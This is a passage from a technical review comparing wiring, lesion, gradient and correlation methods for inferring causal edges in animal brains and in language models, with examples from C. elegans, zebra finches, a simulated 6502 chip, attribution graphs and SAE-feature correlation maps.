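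A measured response is a total effect, and the pairs that passed were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram, so many of the edges are probably indirect. Comparing the responses with synapse counts would therefore be unfair, so Randi and colleagues simulated how signals should spread along all the wired paths. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the predictions were worse than assuming the average response for every pair. Agreement was still poor after they fitted the strength and sign of every wired connection to the measurements.

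Part of the gap comes from signals that travel outside the wiring. In mutant worms that lack one way of releasing signalling molecules outside synapses, the responses agreed somewhat better with anatomy. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons with a connection in normal worms and reliably none in the mutants. This matters for the fly proposal because wiring may be a weak guide to influence, although these signals may matter less in larger brains because they travel by diffusion.

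To compare influence with correlation, Randi and colleagues recorded spontaneous activity in other worms and tried to predict the correlations between neurons. Synapse counts predicted them poorly, and the simulation based on wiring did only somewhat better. The measured responses gave the best predictions, especially when six neurons drove the simulated activity.

That last result suggests that a few neurons act as common inputs to many others, though Randi and colleagues chose the six because they gave the best fit. Other experiments also suggest this. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, inhibiting several highly connected "hub" neurons disrupts correlations across the worm's brain. If a few neurons do act as common inputs, many correlated pairs in the worm may have no influence on each other. The atlas comparison doesn't show how many, because it predicts correlations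 from influences, not influences from correlations.

The atlas has its own limits. The modified worms moved much more slowly than normal ones, at about 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15, so signals may spread differently in them. Responses also varied between trials, sometimes in sign. Inhibition is visible only in neurons that are already active, so the atlas's figure of 11% inhibitory connections is probably too low.

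### Damage far from the silenced neurons

In many experiments, researchers silence a group of neurons and observe behaviour instead of recording from a second neuron. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed how this can mislead. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, then injected their motor cortex with a drug that silences neurons. Performance collapsed, but rats whose motor cortex they had permanently destroyed could still perform the skill 5 to 10 days later. One rat that underwent both procedures failed under the drug but performed normally ten days after the lesion, without any practice in between.

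Otchy and colleagues found a similar result in zebra finches, where they could trace the cause. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, which controls the timing of song. Silencing Nif made the birds' songs degenerate into something like juvenile babbling. After the researchers destroyed Nif, though, the birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days later.

In recordings made during and after Nif lesions, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours, while HVC's activity pattern during song took two to three days to return to normal. A simulation suggested that HVC neurons could have compensated for the lost input by becoming easier to excite.

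Nif does influence HVC, so an edge between them would be correct. But it would be wrong to conclude from the ruined song that Nif supplies part of the information in it. Otchy and colleagues call such an area permissive rather than instructive, because the circuit needs the area's input to keep working properly but gets no essential information from it.

Not every disturbance has such an effect. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond light pulses aimed at Nif's nerve endings in HVC left the song intact in four birds, although such pulses changed HVC activity in anaesthetised birds. A brief, partial disturbance may be too weak to push HVC out of its working range.

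Permanent lesions can also produce the opposite error, hiding a real contribution. *Methods matter* gives the example of two areas that help control eye movements in primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Electrically stimulating either area moves the eyes. Destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, apparently because the other can take over, but destroying both causes a lasting deficit. Someone who tested only single lesions could wrongly conclude that neither area helps control eye movements.

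### Lesions of a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) removed the biological complications by applying neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The chip has 3,510 transistors, its wiring is completely known, and it doesn't adapt to damage. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when disabled, which might suggest that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors" specific to that game.

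The transistors form simple components such as adders, not parts specific to one game, and a game fails if it needs a component that is broken. The lesion results are correct as causal claims about these three games, but they reveal little about what a transistor does and probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth.

Methods based on recorded activity also had trouble. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the transistors' joint activity was far from independent, much as in the salamander retina. Jonas and Kording also applied Granger causality, which infers an influence when one signal's past improves predictions of another. It correctly found that the registers (small stores of data) affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's real influence on the registers.

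Lesions might still reveal connections despite this result. Jonas and Kording measured whether a game started, but measuring how each transistor affected its neighbours would have been a much better test of connections. However, they already had a perfect wiring diagram, and even that did not readily explain how the chip processes information. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip performed a single operation repeatedly, because a failure would then show which parts that operation needs.

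## What can be read directly from an artificial network, and what stays hidden

A researcher with the files of a language model is in much the same position as Jonas and Kording with their simulated microprocessor. The weights and code specify every connection and the order of computation, and the researcher can record or change any activation. Researchers can therefore calculate, even from a single prompt, many edges that a neuroscientist would have to infer. Inference from correlations matters mainly where the calculation takes too much computation or leaves something out.

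### Units in the same layer

The order of computation rules out some edges without any measurement. The neurons in an MLP layer all read the same version of the residual stream, and their outputs reach the stream only when the layer has finished, so no neuron can influence another in its own layer during that pass. The same is true of heads in the same attention layer. If two such units correlate, the cause lies in the text, in earlier layers or in the definition of the units, so an edge between them cannot show influence.

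This rule holds for a fixed text. When a model generates text, a neuron can affect which token comes next, and that token can then affect other neurons in the same layer. Even for a fixed text, two components with the same layer number can influence one another, because a numbered layer usually contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. For example, an attention head in layer 5 can drive an MLP neuron in layer 5.

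Units in one layer can also correlate because the directions they read overlap. Let $u$ and $v$, both of length 1, be the directions along which two neurons of the same MLP layer, or two features of the same SAE, read the activation vector $h$. Their inputs, $u \cdot h$ and $v \cdot h$, have covariance $u^{\top}\Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$. Even if the entries of $h$ were independent with variance 1, this covariance would equal $u \cdot v$, so two directions 60 degrees apart would give inputs with a correlation of 0.5.

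SAEs and transcoders often learn several features for what a reader would call one concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt on which three features responded to the word "Digital", each suited to different capitalisations and contexts. Some autoencoders also create negative correlations between features. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations for each token, so a feature can drop to zero just because others are stronger. The resulting correlations come from the autoencoder and may not correspond to anything in the language model.

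### Edges from gradients

For units in different layers, the usual calculation multiplies a gradient by an activation. Write $a_s$ for the activation of an earlier unit and $h_t$ for the input of a later one, before its own nonlinear function. The edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}.$$

The derivative is the change in $h_t$ per unit of change in $a_s$. The other inputs to $h_t$ are held constant if the edge is meant to show a direct effect, or allowed to respond to the change in $a_s$ if it is meant to show a total effect. A common cause does not distort the result. If C drives A and B but no path leads from A to B, the derivative is zero, even if A and B correlate strongly and nobody recorded C.

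Gradients reliably describe only small changes. If $h_t = \max(0, a_s - 1)$ and $a_s = 2$, the derivative is 1, so the formula gives an edge of 2, but setting $a_s$ to zero lowers $h_t$ only from 1 to 0. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reduced this error with integrated gradients, which average the derivative over several points between the original activation and its replacement. In this example, the derivative is 0 over half of that range and 1 over the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 1, the correct value.

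Marks and colleagues treated the SAE features of a small model, Pythia-70M, as units. They compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated how replacing each feature's activation on one input with its value on the other would change the relative probabilities the model assigned to "is" and "are". The simplest version of the estimate needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all features together. This estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients. They estimated the edges with a similar approximation and kept those above a threshold. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on these agreement tasks.

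Ameisen and colleagues avoid the approximation by making the problem linear. They replace each MLP layer with transcoder features and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors, which are also nonlinear, at their values on the prompt. The weight of an edge is then $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from the source to the target through the residual stream and the attention heads. The source must be in an earlier layer than the target, at the same token or an earlier one. In the resulting attribution graph, each feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

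An exact edge can still differ from the effect of ablating its source. In a hypothetical example, a feature receives inputs of 1.2, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.3 from four sources, a total of 2.0, and is active only when its total input exceeds 1. Removing the first source lowers the total to 0.8, so the feature switches off and its activation falls from 2.0 to 0. The edge of 1.2 is the source's correct contribution to the input, but the ablation changes the activation by 2.0.

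A more serious limit is that the edges exactly describe a substitute model, not necessarily the original. On any one prompt, added error terms make the substitute's activations and outputs match the original's, but the substitute may reach them by different steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, collapsed the Copenhagen chain into features in layer 1 and hid the mutual reinforcement.

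To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to that pair of features over all paths. They also compared the patterns of change that followed a disturbance in the two models. After one layer, the patterns pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore good evidence about short chains but weaker evidence about long ones.

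### Edges between plain neurons

Arora and colleagues calculate edges between the MLP neurons themselves, rather than between substitute features, in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their method, RelP, leaves the model's forward pass unchanged but replaces nonlinear operations with linear ones when computing gradients. On agreement tasks like those of Marks and colleagues, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness, meaning that the model kept nearly all of its performance when every unit outside the circuit was set to its average value.

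Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance of a far smaller model. Part of the difference comes from what each group counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the entries of each component's output vector, while Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, before its final weight matrix mixes them. In Llama, that change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

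To find edges, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which produced up to 500,000 candidate edges per example. They compared total effects with direct effects, which they obtained by blocking the gradient at the MLP layers in between. Direct effects selected better edges, and the strongest 10% of candidates kept over 80% of faithfulness. This result supports the selected edges as a set more strongly than it supports any single edge, because the faithfulness score measures the model's final answer.

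They also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 that had informative descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Finding the same groups in a different model with different units makes it less likely that they are an artifact of the transcoder, although people chose the neurons and the groups by hand.

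Shone and Dunlap (2026) also defend neurons as units in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looks at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But a neuron can still serve unrelated topics at different times. One neuron in Llama promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. This causes little confusion on a single prompt, but over a large body of text the neuron could correlate with both computing features and Bible features.

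*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If neurons turn out to be good units, maps can do without SAEs and their errors. But the neurons would still communicate through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are neurons, which causes a separate problem for reading edges from the weights.

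### Why a large weight can mean little

Gradients give edges for one prompt at a time. Virtual weights (writing weights times reading weights) are the same for every prompt, but a table of them can't be taken as the complete wiring diagram, because any overlap between features also produces a weight. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, so if there are more features than that, some must overlap.

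The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Let the network's only task be to copy each feature to its own output. The ideal weight matrix would be the identity, but the actual one is

$$U = W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The six weights of −0.5 do not contribute to the task. If one feature is active alone, the other two outputs receive a negative input, which the cut-off at zero removes. If two features are active together with strength 1, their outputs are only 0.5 each. Such interference does little harm overall when the features are rarely active together.

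Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks of this kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions. In two networks that started from different random points, the useful weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them.

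The same thing happens in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) examines a transformer that Anthropic researchers trained with a single layer, 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. On the direct path from input to output, the largest weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which would form "INutions". That continuation never occurs in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so the example does not depend on whether an SAE found the right features.

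Chance alone can produce large weights in such a space. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.06, but among 4,096 random directions, the largest overlap with a given direction is over 0.2. Sorting by weight puts these extreme cases at the top. But large weights are not always accidental. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on fragments of Chinese characters.

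A weight can also be misleading when another path cancels its effect. One feature in the tiny model fires on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two paths together add little more than a constant. Someone who read only the direct weights would think the feature tracks position.

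### Filtering weights by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues try to remove interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. For a source $i$ and target $j$ with virtual weight $V_{ij}$, they define expected residual attribution (ERA) and a target-weighted version (TWERA):

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\big], \qquad V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

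The symbol $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Both measures are zero for features that are never active together, so they eliminate many accidental connections. For a feature that promotes the names of games, sorting by TWERA instead of raw weight removed many unrelated concepts from the top of the list and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

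But this brings co-activation back into the map, and the common-input problem with it. If a common cause always activates two features together, each with strength 10, and the accidental weight between them is 0.02, their TWERA is $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$. Another source has a weight of 0.5 onto its target but is active, also at strength 10, in only 2% of the cases where the target is active at its usual strength. Its TWERA is $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 10 = 0.1$. The filter ranks the accidental connection higher, although that connection adds at most 0.2 to its target's input and the other adds 5 when its source is active.

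Co-activation can't create an edge where the weight is exactly zero, but few weights are exactly zero because features overlap. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights had strong TWERA values. Weighting by co-activation also misses the strongest inhibitory edges, which score zero because a feature is never active at the same time as one that always silences it. Both measures also omit paths through attention.

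Olah and colleagues prefer to define interference by ablation, which means removing one weight and checking whether the model's loss (its prediction error) rises. With $n$ features, this takes up to $n^2$ tests, which is impractical for large models. The researchers who built the tiny model instead estimated how much each weight changes the output probabilities, which took less computation. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3. But writing out all the virtual weights expanded 2.9 million parameters into 331 million. Nearly half of a random sample of these weights improved predictions on average, so even a perfect filter for interference would leave far too many for anyone to read.

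### Causes that a map still leaves out

Most maps therefore keep only some units, and anything left out can again be a hidden common input. An omitted unit can create false edges in a correlation map, whereas with calculated edges between the same units it mainly leaves part of the target's activity unexplained. Four kinds of omission matter most.

An attribution graph may omit whole components of the network. Default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The graph also takes attention patterns as given, so it can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.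 Inactive features are also missing from the graph. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, and when the suppression succeeds, it does not appear in the graph.

Earlier tokens are another source of common input. A model that reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" can predict "Sally" with an attention head that retrieves what followed "Aunt" earlier. Several units at the final token may depend on the earlier name, but a map that compares activations only within the same token omits it. Including earlier tokens takes a lot of computation, because with 16,384 features per layer and 1,000 tokens of context, each layer has about 16 million possible causes.

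SAE reconstruction error is easy to dismiss because it seems small. It made up 1–15% of the variance in the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, but removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The error can also cause false edges out of proportion to its size. Let two later units have inputs

$$p = \alpha \cdot z + u \cdot \varepsilon, \qquad q = \beta \cdot z + v \cdot \varepsilon,$$

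where $z$ lists all the recorded features and $\varepsilon$ is the error vector. If the error is uncorrelated with the features, holding $z$ fixed leaves only $u \cdot \varepsilon$ and $v \cdot \varepsilon$. When $u$ and $v$ point the same way, the partial correlation between $p$ and $q$ is 1, even if the error accounts for only 1% of the variance of each. An artificial network has no independent noise to dilute it.

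Attribution graphs at least show this gap as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In one case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. Neuron circuits have no reconstruction error, which is one reason Arora and colleagues give for using them.

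The fourth problem is correlation in the text itself, which can remain even when a map includes every unit.

### Inputs that always move together

Suppose two units, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have equal activations on every token in the data, and a third unit, $z$, copies the first, so $z = x_1$. A regression estimates the weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ in $z = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$. Any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly, including $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(7, -6)$, so the data can't determine how much each unit contributes to $z$.

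Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, does give a single answer. It minimises

$$S\,(1 - b_1 - b_2)^2 + \lambda\,(b_1^2 + b_2^2),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared activations of $x_1$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. The solution is $b_1 = b_2 = S/(2S + \lambda)$, which is practically 0.5 each when the penalty is small. This comes entirely from the penalty. Other methods reach different conclusions about the same three units:

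| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with $z$ | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary regression | undetermined | undetermined |
| Ridge regression, small penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of $z$ | 1 | 0 |
| Share of $z$ lost when the unit is set to zero | 1 | 0 |

Ablating $x_2$ leaves $z$ unchanged, and ablating $x_1$ removes it. This works because the ablation creates a case that the data never contained, in which the two units differ. (How far to trust a model's behaviour in such cases is a question for "How far ablation can serve as the ground truth".)

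Real units are rarely identical, but the separate weights of nearly identical units are still hard to estimate. Suppose $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1, $x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus an independent deviation with a standard deviation of 0.1, and unrecorded inputs add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to $z$. Estimating the weight of $x_2$ to within a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 10,000 independent observations. If the two units were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, 100 observations would be enough.

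### When concepts in the text are correlated

Correlated text can also affect the units themselves, before anyone draws an edge. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using a grammar to generate about 383,000 training sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They made two properties correlate, for example positive sentiment and science, by giving them an unobserved common cause. They kept the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, fixed and changed only the text used to train SAEs and probes (simple classifiers that detect a labelled concept).

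For each concept, Mueller and colleagues measured how closely the best-matching feature followed the true label in test sentences. Probes, which had the labels, did much better than SAEs. Most methods, including the probes, got worse when the correlation between the concepts rose above 0.5. The exception, a type of SAE that learns from differences between pairs of activations, held up until the correlation reached 1. At that point, no method can tell the concepts apart using only the data, for the same reason that regression could not separate $x_1$ from $x_2$. Concepts were also spread across features, and a probe needed at least ten features per concept before adding more brought little benefit.

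They then set the most influential feature for each concept to five times its highest training value and used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed. Most features responded to only one concept, yet changing them affected many others. For a standard SAE on Pythia-70M, the effect on the intended concept averaged only 0.30 of the summed effects on all unrelated ones. That sum probably covers seven to nine values, such as "past tense" and "fantasy", so the intended effect was still two or three times a typical side effect. The side effects were substantial, though such strong steering may have increased them.

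For that SAE, the ratio was 0.30 whether the correlation in the training text was 0.1 or 0.9, so correlated training text does not explain the side effects. Changing a feature that closely follows a single concept can still influence several others. Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects are predictable once measured.

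## Network maps drawn from activation correlations

Researchers can calculate many edges of an artificial network from its weights and gradients, but several groups have instead drawn maps from activation correlations, often with graph tools from neuroscience. These groups have also tested their maps by intervening on the networks, sometimes with striking results. How strongly those results support the edges depends on what each group changed and measured.

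### Early maps of vision networks

Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, mapped image-classification networks as graphs with a node for every neuron in every layer and one for each output class. They ran test images through the network and computed the Spearman correlation for each pair of nodes, which compares ranks and so also detects relationships that rise or fall steadily without following a straight line. They connected pairs with correlations above 0.3, a threshold they chose by trial to keep the graph in one piece. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this left 184,144 edges among 4,012 nodes, about 2% of all pairs.

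An algorithm for finding densely connected communities put the vehicle classes in one group and the animals in two others. Horta and colleagues then removed neurons from three networks in order of centrality in the graph. Accuracy fell quickly when they started with the neurons that had the highest PageRank, a score that gives more weight to connections with well-connected neighbours, and stayed stable for longer when they started with the lowest. A neuron's degree, the sum of its edge weights, was a less reliable guide. On a dataset of clothing, the pattern was the reverse of what they expected.

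The obvious common driver here is image content, since any two neurons that respond to ships will correlate over a test set that contains ships. Partial correlation could remove some of this correlation, but *Functional Network* (2022), which draws similar maps, uses plain correlation because partial correlation is hard to estimate for so many neurons. Monnier Weil, Horta and colleagues later extended the approach to transformers in *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models* (2025).

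Another early method is easy to mistake for a correlation map. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, describe their edges as "functional connectivity", but they calculate them from gradients. For a neuron $m$ in one layer and $n$ in the next, the score is the average over sample images of

$$|a_m|\;\frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert}{\partial a_m},$$

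where $a_m$ and $a_n$ are the two activations. The method has no threshold. It keeps a fixed number $k$ of neurons per layer, choosing those with the highest total scores to the neurons already chosen in neighbouring layers, and repeats until the choice stops changing. With $k = 5$, it recovered all four neurons of a car-detecting circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

When Rajaram and colleagues chose the most active neurons for each concept without using the gradient, they got a largely different set. Removing those neurons damaged recognition of the concept much less than removing the ones chosen with the gradient. Evidently, many neurons respond strongly to a concept but contribute little to the answer, and a map based on correlation would tend to include them.

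To test their circuits, Rajaram and colleagues trained a network to recognise pairs of objects, such as a sports car beside a loafer. They set the sports-car circuit's neurons in one layer to zero and let only the circuit's neurons in the next layer respond, restoring all others to their normal values. The network then gave roughly equal probability to every class that contained a loafer. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they removed a circuit that reads writing in images. Accuracy on traffic lights with the wrong colour written over them rose from 3% to 87%. These results are strong evidence that the groups matter. The edges in these circuits also have much better support than a correlation would give them, but neither experiment tests a single edge, because the first cuts all $k^2$ connections between two layers at once and the second removes a whole circuit.

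### Predicting how well a model reads a text

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, compare units within one layer of a language model. The units are the individual numbers in the residual stream at that layer. GPT-2 has 768 of them per layer, and Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they used, has 5,120. The model reads a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, and they compute the Pearson correlation (the $r$ defined earlier) between every pair of units across those tokens, which gives a separate graph for each text.

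They then trained a probe to predict the model's perplexity on the text from the graph alone. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave each token, so a high value means poor predictions. On held-out texts, the better of two probes explained 91% of the variance in perplexity for GPT-2, 89% for Pythia-160M and 91% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The best probes that used the activations themselves explained only 40%, 43% and 42%. Discarding the weakest 90% of the graph's edges barely changed the result, and keeping just the strongest 1% still explained more than 60% of the variance.

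None of these edges can represent an influence, because units at the same depth do not act on one another while the model reads a fixed text. The graph can still contain information about the text, and it gives the probe far more inputs, about 590,000 entries for GPT-2 compared with 768 units.

Position is one likely driver. In many transformers, a few numbers in the residual stream take extreme values at the first token. Suppose that two units vary independently with variance 1, except that both have the value $M$ at the first of $T$ tokens. Their correlation is then approximately

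$$r = \frac{M^2/T}{1 + M^2/T}.$$

With $M = 50$, this is 0.91 for a text of 256 tokens and 0.71 for one of 1,024. A single token has created a strong edge, whose strength depends on the length of the text. Length should also affect perplexity, because later tokens can be predicted from more context. A probe could therefore predict perplexity partly from length, without using any relationship between the units beyond their shared response to the first token. A probe given only the text's length would be a useful baseline. The kind of text probably also affects both the edges and perplexity, since computer code and news reports contain different tokens and differ in predictability.

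Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs, the units with the highest degree. For two Qwen models, they averaged the graphs over all texts and took the top 50 units. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in every individual text. This consistency suggests that the hubs arise more from something the texts share, such as position, than from their content.

Zheng and colleagues set 1% of the units in a middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models to zero at every token, about 9 units in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. They measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Removing the hubs did the most damage in every model, with drops ranging from 45.4% in the smallest to 69.8% in the largest.

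Removing hubs did more harm than removing the most active units, so hubs are clearly important, and not just because they are highly active. Zheng and colleagues also take the result as causal evidence that the models use their topology, but the experiment supports only a claim about the nodes, which the graph helped to find. Setting a hub to zero removes everything that later layers would have read from it, and that would damage the model even if the hub correlated with no other unit.

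The same applies to a single unit called a "STEM neuron". Forcing it to fixed values changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in the social sciences. The unit was found by searching through many others, so the ratio is probably somewhat inflated.

### Modules of co-active features

Deng and colleagues, whose China and Nigeria clusters appeared earlier, connect two features in adjacent layers when their activations correlate above 0.9. They build each graph from one short prompt with three worked examples followed by a question, such as what the capital city of China is. A feature can enter the graph only if it is among the five most active in its layer on at least one token, and they exclude features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.

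Token identity alone can create these edges. If two features are active on the same single token and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, however strong the activations are, and the edge between them is effectively based on one observation. The country appears only once in the prompt. Up to five features per layer can enter the graph from that token, so it can produce up to 25 perfect correlations between each pair of adjacent layers.

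The clusters nevertheless work well for steering, including for changes other than swapping countries. The test questions were worded differently from the prompts that produced the clusters. The table gives success rates for changing the concept (China to Nigeria), the relation (capital to language) or both.

| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
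| Translation of words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for verbs are much weaker on average and vary widely between relations. Steering the model towards the first letter of a verb worked 81% of the time and towards its capitalised form 31%. Steering it towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that synonyms and antonyms have no single correct answer, and that attention heads may handle such relations better than groups of features do.

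Some clusters probably had the wrong labels. When Deng and colleagues steered the model towards "sink" in questions about the past tense, it produced "sought" and "slid", so the "sink" cluster may represent words that begin with "s". The automatic feature descriptions were no more reliable. None of the clusters from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

The verb clusters were also less specific to their task. Removing the country clusters left accuracy at 100% on the verb task and 93% on translation, while removing the verb clusters reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation. Deng and colleagues chose the clusters for each concept and relation partly by hand, after seeing how removing them changed the model's output. The success rates therefore describe clusters selected this way and may not hold for others the algorithm returns.

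### One signal measured twice

In a transformer, an edge between adjacent layers may only show that a signal has stayed in the residual stream, not that the later layer has computed something from the earlier one. SAEs trained on the stream at successive layers can each learn the same signal, which then appears as a separate node for each layer.

Let $p$ be the strength of some direction in the stream at one layer. The next layer adds its own output, so the strength becomes $q = p + w$, where $w$ is whatever that layer wrote along the direction. If $w$ is independent of $p$ and has $s^2$ times its variance, the correlation between the two measurements is

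$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}.$$

This exceeds 0.9 whenever $s^2$ is below 0.23. If the layer writes nothing along that direction, the correlation is 1.

Ablation would confirm such an edge. Setting the earlier feature to zero removes the signal from the stream, so the later feature drops too. The earlier node does influence the later one, so the edge is not spurious as defined here, but it is still a mistake to read it as a step in a computation.

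The concept clusters of Deng and colleagues look much like signals carried forward from the input. Eight of the ten country clusters begin in the first layer, and China's runs through nearly every layer. Deng and colleagues infer that the model represents concrete entities early and abstract relations late. They may be right, but the identity of the token "China" enters the residual stream before the first layer, so carrying it forward would produce the same pattern.

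A long cluster can also include features that are only weakly correlated with each other. If every layer adds 20% to the variance of a signal, the signal's values at neighbouring layers correlate at 0.91 and pass the threshold, while its values twenty layers apart correlate at only 0.16.

Repeated measurement may explain part of the success in steering. On country facts, clusters beat the single most influential feature for changing concepts, relations (93% against 83%), and both together (90% against 75%). Deng and colleagues conclude that the model spreads concepts over populations of features. However, a cluster lets them change a signal at each layer it covers, whereas the single feature changes it once and later layers may restore it. A fairer baseline would change one direction in all the cluster's layers.

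Transcoder features offer a partial check, because setting one to zero removes only what a single MLP adds and leaves the carried signal in place. In a small proof-of-concept trial with transcoders on the translation task, steering worked about 27% of the time. The drop is consistent with a large role for the carried signal, but other differences could explain it.

### What the interventions test

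The three correlation maps differ in almost every choice, but all of their main interventions change units and measure the model's final output.

| Map | Units | Correlation across | Edges kept | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta and colleagues | Neurons in any layer, output classes | Test images | Above 0.3 | Remove neurons by centrality |
| Zheng and colleagues | Residual-stream entries in one layer | Tokens of one text | All, or the strongest | Zero the top 1% of units |
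| Deng and colleagues | SAE features in adjacent layers | Tokens of one prompt | Above 0.9 | Zero or amplify whole clusters |

The interventions use only the list of hubs or clusters from each map, so deleting every edge wouldn't change their results. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a map with correct edges from one whose edges are all false but whose groups are useful.

*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a test of edges in models that process both images and text. The test replaces a unit's activation with that of its partner on a strong edge, with the negative of the partner's activation, or with random values. If two units correlate strongly and have similar scales, one is nearly a copy of the other, so swapping in the partner's activation should do little harm and swapping in its negative should do more, whatever the source of the correlation.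 The test can therefore show that one unit can substitute for the other, but not that one drives the other.

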